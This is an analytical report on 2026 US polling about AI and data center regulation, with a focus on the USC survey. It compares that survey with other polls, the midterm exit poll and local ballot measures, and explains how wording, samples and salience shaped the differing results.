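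States may act sooner. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger rules or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to the Associated Press story *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026). Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, came to support a moratorium during the campaign and also wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. After the election, he said he was considering rules on disclosing water and energy use, on community support for projects and on protecting other customers from data centers' energy costs. In Texas, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who will be able to keep, change or end his pause on permits when she becomes governor in January.

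## Do other polls find the same demand for regulation?

Other polls in 2026 also found that far more Americans think the government regulates AI too little than too much. But the share who said "too little" or "not enough" ranged from 45% to 74%, below the 76% in the USC survey. No other pollster seems to have asked whether the government regulates data centers enough, so USC's figure of 78% can't be compared directly with another poll's. The nearest comparison is opposition to building data centers, which grew quickly during the year.

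### Polls on AI regulation

At least three other organizations asked in 2026 whether AI was regulated enough. The Quinnipiac University Poll and the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed adults. The Center Square (2026), a news service, surveyed registered voters through the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights.

| Poll and dates | People asked | Question and answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
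| USC survey, October | 2,980 people from a probability panel, online | Whether the government is doing too little (full wording and answers not published) | 76% too little |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens from a probability panel, mostly online | Whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much, 1% not sure |
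| The Center Square, June 1–4 | 2,585 registered voters | Whether there is too little, too much or about the right amount of government regulation | 45% too little, 23% about right, 13% too much, 18% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23 | 1,397 adults, by telephone at random numbers | Whether the government is doing enough, or not | 74% not enough, 13% enough, 13% no opinion |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20 | 1,330 adult citizens from a probability panel, mostly online | Same as in the summer | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much, 1% not sure |

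Navigator's polls are not in the table because they asked whether there should be more regulation, not whether there was enough.

Only The Center Square's figure is below half. Even in that poll, people who said "too little" outnumbered those who said "too much" by more than three to one. In the summer Pennsylvania survey, the ratio was eight to one.

Demand for regulation seems to have risen slowly. In Quinnipiac University's (2026) table of past results, the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 16% to 13%, and the share who said "enough" from 15% to 13%. If both samples were about the same size, the margin of error on the five-point rise is about ±4 points, so the rise is probably real but could be very small.

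The small rise between the two Pennsylvania surveys may be due to chance. Among people who answered both surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share who said "too little" rose by 3.4 points, with a 95% range of −0.3 to +7.1.

### Why the results range from 45% to 76%

The number of people who were "not sure" explains part of the difference. In The Center Square's poll, 18% gave that answer, which Mike Noble, the founder of the polling firm, said was higher than on many of its other questions. He thought many voters had not made up their minds about a new subject. Only 1% were unsure in each Pennsylvania survey, perhaps because that answer was less prominent.

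Pollsters treat "not sure" answers in different ways. Pew Research Center (2026), for example, counts them separately when it offers "not sure" as an option. When it doesn't, it groups telephone respondents who say they don't know with people who skip the question.

Leaving out undecided voters raises The Center Square's figure from 45% to 56% and the summer Pennsylvania figure from 68% to 69%, which shrinks the gap between the two polls from 23 points to about 14. Even if every undecided voter in The Center Square's poll had said "too little", its figure would have been 63%, still below the Pennsylvania figure and 13 points below USC's. Offering a "not sure" option therefore cannot explain the whole difference between the polls.

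Offering the middle answer, "about the right amount", probably affects the results too. Quinnipiac University Poll did not offer it and found that 74% said "not enough", compared with 65% in the same month in the spring Pennsylvania survey, which did offer it. The margin of error on this nine-point gap is about ±4 points. In Pennsylvania, 26% chose the middle answer. If about a third of them would have said "not enough" when given only two choices, that would explain the gap. But Quinnipiac also used live interviewers, while most people in the Pennsylvania survey answered online, so these two results alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from the missing answer.

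The wording of the question may have had a smaller effect. According to The Center Square, its question was about how much regulation there is, while the USC and Pennsylvania questions were about what the government does. Someone who knows nothing about AI law may feel unable to judge the amount of regulation but still think officials are doing too little.

Mentioning a drawback can change the result more. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might allow countries such as China to lead in AI. Limited regulation was riskier according to 43%, strict rules according to 33%, and 23% were not sure. This is a different question from whether the government does enough, since a person could fear strict rules and still want slightly more regulation than exists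 now.

#### The questions that came first

Earlier questions in a poll can make people more worried. If Quinnipiac asked its March questions in the order it published them, people answered 11 others about AI before the one on regulation. These covered their concerns about AI, how much they trusted it, and whether it would do more harm than good in daily life, education and health care. The last of the 11 was whether businesses were doing enough to be transparent about AI, "or not", and 76% said they were not. The regulation question had the same form, so some people may have repeated their answer.

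The two Pennsylvania surveys allow a rough test of this effect. Their question numbers suggest that people rated AI's expected impact on several areas of life just before answering the question on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center changed the list of areas between the surveys. The spring list included medical research, where most people expected AI to help. The summer list included privacy, children's safety and jobs, and had no area where most people expected AI to help.

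On average, the share expecting a negative impact exceeded the share expecting a positive one by 14 points for the spring list and 40 points for the summer list. Yet the share who said "too little" rose by only 2.5 points. The more negative list therefore seems to have had little effect, unless something else in those four months reduced support for regulation.

If USC asked about trust in big tech companies before it asked about regulation, that could have raised the demand for regulation.

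#### The people who answered

Surveying only registered voters does not seem to explain The Center Square's low figure. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Urgency is a different measure, but such a high figure would be surprising if voters cared much less about regulation than other adults. The mix of parties doesn't explain the low figure either, because Democrats and Republicans were each more than 30 points less likely to say "too little" in The Center Square's poll than in the USC survey.

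The Center Square's poll differs most from the others among young people. It found that 37% of people aged 18 to 29 said "too little", compared with 55% of people over 65. In the summer Pennsylvania survey, the figures were 74% for the younger group and 70% for people aged 65 and over. Quinnipiac found 78% among Gen Z and 74% among baby boomers.

Noble attributes the age difference to young people's greater experience with technology. The Pennsylvania data offer little support for this. Heavy users of AI made up 37% of people under 30 and 21% of people aged 65 and over, but they were only seven or eight points less likely than other people to say "too little". Differences in AI use would therefore make young people about one point less likely to say "too little", compared with the 18-point difference Noble was trying to explain.

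Noble's recruitment method could matter, but The Center Square's article does not describe it. Some people in volunteer panels click through surveys quickly to earn the reward, and random clicking spreads answers evenly across the choices. With four choices, about three in four young people would have had to click at random to lower the figure from 74% to 37%, so careless answers could explain at most part of the difference.

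#### The date

Timing cannot be the main cause of the gap between The Center Square's 45% and the summer Pennsylvania survey's 68%, because the second poll began less than two weeks after the first ended. Voter registration is an unlikely cause of the low figure, and the evidence also limits how much undecided respondents could have contributed. Wording, earlier questions and recruitment remain possible causes, but these polls cannot separate their effects. To do that, a pollster would have to give different versions of the question to random parts of the same sample.

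The difference in dates may explain more of the eight-point gap between USC's 76% and the summer Pennsylvania figure. The margin of error on that gap is about ±4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. USC asked its question about three months later, after a busy September for AI politics. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

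But if demand for regulation had kept rising at the rate between the Pennsylvania surveys, it would have gained only about two points by October. The other six points could come from a faster rise in the autumn, differences between the panels or the answers USC offered. Leaving out "about the right amount" as an answer might be enough to explain all six.

### No match for the data center question

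Several pollsters have come close to asking whether the government regulates data centers enough:

- Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) gives the wording of a June poll of 1,129 likely voters. It asked whether Congress should pass a law to regulate data center construction nationally or leave the issue to state and local governments. Someone who wanted no new rules at all had no obvious answer.
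- Napolitan News Service also asked who should make decisions about data centers, not whether there were enough rules.
- Verasight's *More Americans want to limit AI data centers than welcome them* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,000 people. They chose between limiting data centers because of the electricity, land and water they use and welcoming them for the jobs and investment. The result was 53% for limits and 25% for a welcome, with 22% not sure.

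Verasight's question is the closest of these, but "limit" could mean either stricter rules or fewer buildings. Each answer option also included a reason, so people had to accept both together.

The 78% for data centers is therefore harder to check than the 76% for AI. Both figures come from the same respondents, so anything that raised one probably raised the other. If it raised both by eight points, as in the comparison with Pennsylvania, the Pennsylvania survey would have found about 70% on a similar question about data centers. This is a rough guess, because opinions on data centers were changing faster than opinions on AI regulation.

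### Opposition to building data centers

Many more pollsters have asked whether people would accept a data center near their home. In most of these polls, opponents far outnumber supporters, although the percentages differ widely. The last column of the table leaves out people who did not take a side.

| Poll and dates | Oppose | Support | Neither or not sure | Opponents among people who took a side |
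|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Jones for Gallup, March 2–18 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23 | 65% | 24% | 11% | 73% |
| Napolitan News Service, May 5–6 | 40% | 49% | 11% | 45% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |

Among people who took a side, opposition in the three polls from February and March differs by only three points. Overall opposition was 49%, 65% and 71%, but nearly all of that difference comes from people who chose "neither" in the Pennsylvania survey, an answer that Gallup did not offer. Unlike the Pennsylvania survey, Gallup and Quinnipiac mentioned AI in their questions, but this seems to have had little effect.

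Napolitan's poll is the exception, but probably not because its respondents were registered voters. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports an August poll of 2,045 registered voters for Heatmap Pro, in which 75% opposed a data center near their community. Opposition grew between May and August, but a 35-point rise is very unlikely. Napolitan's sample may have been unusual, or earlier questions may have made data centers sound attractive.

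#### How opposition grew

The best evidence of a trend comes from pollsters who repeated their own questions. In the Pennsylvania surveys, opposition to new data centers nearby rose by 12 points in four months, with a 95% range of 7 to 17 points. It rose by 12.5 points among people who answered both surveys, so differences between the two samples do not explain the increase. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44% of all adults.

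Navigator found a larger change over a longer period. Boudreau reports that opposition to a local data center rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026, and strong opposition from 17% to 36%. The share who thought data centers were bad for the country rose from 18% to 41%. In Heatmap's polls, strong support for a nearby data center fell from 13% to 4% in a year. Kennedy describes a similar shift in Pew's polls between January and September, with more people saying data centers are bad for the environment and energy costs.

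The ABC News poll, conducted with the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos, came out on October 21, the same month as the USC survey, and also used a probability panel. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own community. These results confirm that data centers were unpopular when USC asked about regulating them, but they don't confirm that people thought the rules were too weak.

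Some people who oppose data centers may not hold that view firmly. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people in its June poll claimed to know a lot about data centers. Someone who has only heard complaints might become more or less opposed after learning about a particular project.

### Why opposition and demand for regulation are different views

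Opposing a local data center is different from wanting the government to control the industry more closely, and a person can hold one view without the other. An electrician might welcome a data center for the work but want the owner to pay for its power lines. A neighbor might think the existing rules are good enough but not want the noise and traffic.

Nuclear power shows that strict regulation does not end local opposition. The federal government regulates nuclear plants closely, yet 53% of Americans told Gallup in March that they would oppose one in their area. That is well below the 71% who would oppose a local data center. Jones reports that opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

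Many people also oppose a data center near them but not data centers in general. In YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026), based on an August poll, only 51% said that building data centers was bad for the country. So at least one in eight Americans opposed a local data center without holding that broader view.

Some reasons for opposing a local data center are also reasons to regulate it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Rules can address all of these, for instance by making a company pay more for electricity or use less water. But in a separate Gallup survey, about one in five opponents mentioned their quality of life, including traffic, population growth and better uses for the land. These people might oppose a data center under any rules.

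Chalfant (2026) reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for statewide moratoriums on data centers weakens when companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing the local environmental impact.

The regional results suggest that demand for regulation can be higher where opposition to local data centers is lower. In Gallup's poll, opposition to a local data center was lowest in the West, at 63%, and highest in the Midwest and South, at 76% and 75%. In the USC survey, demand for more regulation of AI was highest in the West and lowest in the South, and the figures for data centers were similar. The comparison is rough, since Gallup asked seven months earlier and its regional figures have wide margins of error. But if opposition to local data centers were the main reason for wanting regulation, demand should be higher in the South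 than in the West.

Opposition to local data centers also grew much faster than demand for AI regulation between the Pennsylvania surveys. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center did not ask about regulating data centers, so demand for that may have risen along with the opposition. USC could test how closely opposition to data centers and demand for regulating them are linked by asking the same people about both, and again a few months later.

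## How do the findings compare with the midterm exit polls?

In the exit poll for the November 3 elections, 76% of voters opposed having a data center in their community. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were opposed, just as majorities of both parties in the USC survey wanted more regulation. But a person can oppose a local data center without wanting stricter rules, so the exit poll does not directly test USC's main findings.

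The exit poll also measured how much data centers mattered to people's votes, which the USC survey did not. Fifty-six percent of voters called them a crucial or major factor, but in an NBC News poll in October, only 3% of respondents had named them the country's most important issue. Commentators still disagree about whether data centers affected the result.

### One poll with several names

CBS News, NBC News and the Associated Press (AP) all published exit poll results from the same survey, the Voter Poll. The research firm SSRS conducted it for them and for ABC News, CNN, Fox News and MS Now. According to the methods statement for the previous year's poll (SSRS, 2025), the news organizations prepare the questionnaire together, and each may put its own name on the poll.

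SSRS (2026) describes the Voter Poll as a merger of the networks' old exit poll with AP VoteCast, the survey that AP used in general elections from 2018 to 2024. The AP story WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026) explains its two parts:

- From October 22 to November 3, SSRS surveyed voters in all 50 states, with a target of about 75,000. It invited a random sample from state lists of registered voters and also used its own probability panel. It added members of a panel that anyone can volunteer to join, after checking that they were registered. SSRS contacted people who had not yet voted again on election day to confirm their choice.
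- On November 3, interviewers questioned people at polling places in 15 states, including Ohio, Texas and Georgia, with a target of about 25,000.

SSRS then combined the answers and weighted them to match its estimate of who voted. "Exit poll" is a loose name, since about three in four of the planned interviews were to take place away from polling places. The share may be even higher in the national results. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) gives national figures for about 79,500 people, well short of the planned 100,000, so these figures may leave out most of the interviews at polling places.

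Sampling error is very small in a poll of this size. ABC's tables show that SSRS asked only half of the respondents some questions, but even with half the sample and a design effect as high as 4, the margin of error on the 76% would be less than a point. Mistakes in estimating who voted, or unusual opinions among the volunteers, could cause larger errors.

The news organizations' results also do not confirm each other, because they share a source. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts "three Election Day voter surveys" and reports that opposition to a local data center was 76% in NBC's, 76% in CBS's and about three-quarters in AP's, but all three figures come from the same answers.

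### Opposition and weight in the vote

According to Lundry's summary of the CBS results, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center. So did most voters in cities, suburbs and rural areas, and in both Republican and Democratic states. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports large majorities against a local data center in every Senate battleground.

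For the second question, voters rated how much the issue counted in their vote for Congress. The 56% combines the 23% who called it crucial and the 33% who called it a major factor. AP's figure is much lower, at about one in four, because AP counted only the voters who answered "crucial".

CBS News describes the subject of this question as "AI data centers", while Lundry describes NBC's result as covering "AI and data centers". If voters rated both together, the 56% would include some people who cared about AI's effect on jobs or children but had no strong opinion on data centers.

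### The USC survey and the exit poll side by side

A dash in the table means that there is no comparable figure.

| | USC survey | Exit poll |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,980, representing all adults | About 79,500, representing people who voted |
| Dates | October | October 22 to November 3 |
| What the data center question measured | Whether the government does too little to regulate them | Whether voters oppose one in their community |
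| All | 78% too little | 76% opposed |
| Democrats | 88% | 87% |
| Independents | 73% (including others) | 78% |
| Republicans | 69% | 62% |
| Weight in the vote | – | 56% crucial or major |
| Regulation of AI | 76% too little | – |
| Trust over data centers | 71% have none at all in big tech companies, 59% distrust the national government | – |

In both surveys, a majority of each party was critical of data centers, with Democrats the most critical and Republicans the least. The surveys used different sample sources and different questions, so a flaw in USC's panel or wording is unlikely to be the only reason that most Republicans in its survey were critical.

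The national figures of 78% and 76% are similar by coincidence, and neither confirms the other. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 54% would have held both views, but up to 22% could have opposed a local data center without wanting more regulation.

The party results also suggest that the two questions measured different things. Republicans were seven points more likely to want regulation in the USC survey than to oppose a local data center in the exit poll. Independents were five points more likely to oppose a local data center than to want regulation. Some Republicans may be willing to have a data center nearby if its owner has to follow stricter rules. The differences could also come from how each survey decided who counted as an independent.

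Voters tend to oppose data centers more when asked about their own community. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% over data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. The USC question, as reported, did not mention a place.

#### Adults and voters

Midterm voters are older than adults in general. In ABC's results, 70% of voters were 45 or over, while people of roughly that age make up about 52% of adults. This matters little for the comparison, because USC found only a small difference between generations. Its corrected figures for data centers are probably 79% for older people and 75% for younger ones, so the overall figure would have risen by less than a point if 70% of the sample had been older.

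Adjusting for party also changes the result little. In the exit poll, 34% of voters called themselves Democrats, 33% Republicans and 33% independents or something else. Applying those shares to USC's party results gives 77% who want more regulation of data centers, compared with the published 78%. Voters could still differ from nonvoters of the same age and party, for example because they follow politics more closely.

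#### Regulation and trust

The exit poll probably did not ask whether the government regulates AI or data centers enough, or whether voters trust tech companies. Lundry's detailed summary of the results includes no such question.

Lundry also describes the closest evidence on trust, a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the pollster TrueDot.ai on October 29. In that survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. This fits USC's finding that most people distrust the national government over data centers. But the TrueDot.ai result concerns politicians, and people may distrust companies for different reasons.

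### How 56% and 3% can both be right

The disagreement over the election is about salience, or how much an issue matters to voters, rather than which side they take. The table shows how much the results depend on the question asked.

| Poll | What people were judging | Result for data centers or AI |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
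| Exit poll | Weight of the issue in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | Whether candidates' positions influenced their vote at all, and then how much | 33% influenced |
| Boudreau for Navigator, September | Priorities for the president and Congress | 16% (AI) |
| TrueDot.ai | Priority for Washington in 2027 | 10% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
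| TrueDot.ai | Most important issue in their vote | 3% |

#### Rating one issue and choosing among many

When people rate issues separately, they can call all of them important. In the exit poll, 90% of voters rated government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Together with the 56% for data centers, these shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to almost four of the five issues.

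PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Because each voter chose only one issue, that left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

A voter who considers data centers a major factor but cares more about the cost of living would be among the 56% in the exit poll but not the 3% in the NBC poll. If everyone in the 56% cared more about some other issue, nobody would name data centers first.

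People who name an issue as the most important would probably also call it crucial. So if the exit poll and the NBC poll are comparable, only about one in eight of the 23% who called data centers crucial would have named them the most important issue. This is a rough estimate, since a voter may consider one issue the country's biggest problem but vote because of another.

Navigator's 16% falls between the two because respondents could evidently choose more than one priority. Boudreau reports 60% for inflation and the cost of living, 44% for jobs and the economy and 38% for health care, which add up to more than 100%. Also, the 16% is for AI, not data centers. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a similar order in an AP-NORC survey, with the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

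Issues also overlap, so a voter whose main worry about data centers is the electric bill may choose "cost of living" from a list. In TrueDot.ai's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their biggest worry about data centers, ahead of harm from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of that issue voters could see and vote against. A low ranking for data centers may therefore understate their influence, although they don't account for all the anger about prices.

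#### The effect of asking "how much"

TrueDot.ai also tested the effect of question wording by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In the first half, 57% reported an influence, compared with 33% in the second.

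If the design effect were the same as in the spring Pennsylvania survey, the margin of error on this 24-point gap would be about ±6 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. OpenAI, which needs data centers to run its AI systems, paid for the survey and might prefer politicians to think the issue matters little. That interest could affect the choice of questions, but it would not explain a difference between two random halves of the same sample.

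Asking "how much" assumes some influence, and people may say an issue mattered because the interviewer brought it up. The exit poll's 56% may be too high for the same reason. But a yes-or-no question may miss people for whom data centers were one of several small reasons. The experiment shows that salience is hard to measure, and the true share could lie between the two results or outside them.

### The local ballot measures

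In some places, people could vote on data centers directly, and opponents almost always won. Christian Britschgi, writing in *Reason* the day after the election, counted 41 local measures, of which opponents won 39. Lundry, who ran a website tracking the measures, counted 47 in ten states, of which opponents won 46. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counted towns rather than measures.

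The totals depend partly on what counts as a data center measure. Nine of Lundry's 47 measures did not use the words "data center" on the ballot. Some towns also voted on more than one measure. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four decisions to rezone a total of about 546 acres for data centers, by about 80% each time, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

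Across Lundry's 47 measures, 73% of about 260,000 votes went to the side that wanted restrictions, close to the 76% in the exit poll. This is good evidence that people mean what they tell pollsters, because the votes had real consequences in many of the towns. But the places were not typical, since measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute. The measures also drew few voters compared with the Texas Senate race, in which more than 9.5 million people voted.

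The size of the majority depended on the type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
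| General planning rules that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires the developer of a very large data center to post a bond before getting a tax break. The measure passed with 87% of the vote.

The weak result for planning rules is surprising, because voters in ARI's July poll preferred clear rules to a moratorium by 57% to 23%. One explanation is that these rules also apply to other kinds of development, so a farmer or shop owner might oppose them for reasons unrelated to data centers. In Harwood, North Dakota, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Without Harwood, average support for planning rules rises to 57%. Perry's result suggests that voters support conditions that clearly apply to data centers, though it was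 only one vote.

Most of these measures let voters accept or reject data centers, or certain sizes of them. The results therefore support the exit poll's finding of local opposition more directly than they support USC's finding on regulation. They do not show that data centers helped one party, since a person could vote against a data center and for a Republican on the same ballot.

### Did data centers change who won?

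In the exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center and 93% voted for a Republican in the House election, so at least 55% did both.

CBS News writes that opposition to data centers benefited Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted for them. But Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers, so most opponents would have voted Democratic even if the issue had not influenced anyone. In ABC's results, 98% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 6% of Republicans voted for a Democrat. If opponents of data centers had voted like everyone else in their party group, about 59% of them would have chosen a Democrat, compared with 54% of all voters. Only a share well above 59% would suggest that the issue changed people's votes, and even then other differences between opponents and other voters could explain it.

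The same problem applies to Ohio's Senate race. CBS News (2026) reports that voters who opposed a local data center backed Sherrod Brown, who had attacked the Republican incumbent over data centers and won by about five points. But party loyalty could also explain why these voters backed him.

#### The winning candidates

Several prominent critics of data centers won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), an AP story, says that Democrats with hard-line positions took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. All three states have many data centers. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, adds that super PACs in favor of AI struggled to turn their spending into victories. (A super PAC is a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, independently of the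 candidates.)

These results fit the view that data centers mattered, but Democrats did well almost everywhere. By the morning after the election, ABC News had projected that they would gain seven Senate seats. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) gives a broader explanation, that most voters were exhausted and exasperated by Trump. A candidate who criticized data centers could therefore have won without the issue.

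#### The advertisements

Advertising might seem a better test, since some candidates campaigned on data centers more than others. Britschgi cites an analysis, posted on X after the election, in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Before the election, campaign staff from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

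Britschgi still considers the midterm a "data center election" and suggests that the advertisements failed to help because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, leaving little difference between them on the issue. That is possible, but the result could also reflect where candidates chose to advertise on the issue. If Democrats did so mainly in Republican areas, where they needed to win over Republican voters, those who ran the advertisements would do worse on average than other Democrats even if the advertisements worked.

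A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with what past elections in the district would predict. If Democrats who advertised about data centers beat that prediction by as much as similar Democrats who did not, the advertisements probably made little difference. Researchers would also need to account for how much each campaign spent.

There should be enough races for such a study. According to AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, campaigns and other groups spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million.

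#### The Hart Research poll

The same article describes a post-election poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, the advocacy group behind some of the earlier research on trust. Voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers. Neither party had an advantage in August, according to Climate Power. A majority of those polled also thought that Trump and his party gave data centers priority over the public, by a margin of 56% to 20%.

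If the August figure is comparable, Democrats gained a lot of ground on the issue during the campaign. This would be a change from September, when Boudreau found that many people trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers. However, the Democrats' advantage on the issue did not necessarily win them votes. People who have decided to vote for a party often come to prefer it on other issues, so some of the 21 points may be a result of the Democrats' popularity rather than a cause.

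Climate Power also has an interest in the result, because it wants the new Democratic majority in Congress to make tech companies pay for the power and grid infrastructure that their data centers need. The poll covered only battleground districts, where voters probably saw more of the advertising than people elsewhere, so its figure of 21 points is not comparable with the party results in the national exit poll or the USC survey.

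#### What voters say they would do

Some pollsters ask people directly whether an issue would change their vote. In POLITICO's October survey story, *Poll* (2026), 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed data centers. Candidates who favored building them had slight support in January, but Americans had since become more likely to oppose such candidates.

The change since January is informative, but the 47% probably includes many people who would have voted for a Democrat anyway. It is also easy for people to say they are "more likely" to vote for a candidate who shares their opinion. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* says that opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the midterms, but the 57% in its title measures opposition, not its effect on anyone's vote.

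A small group of voters could still have decided a close race. In Ohio, Brown received 50% of the vote and Jon Husted 45%. If data centers led 3% of voters to switch from Husted to Brown, that would have moved the margin by six points, enough to change the winner. None of these polls shows that so many people switched. The 3% who named data centers as their most important issue probably included many who would have voted Democratic anyway, while some people who ranked the issue lower may have changed their vote because of it.
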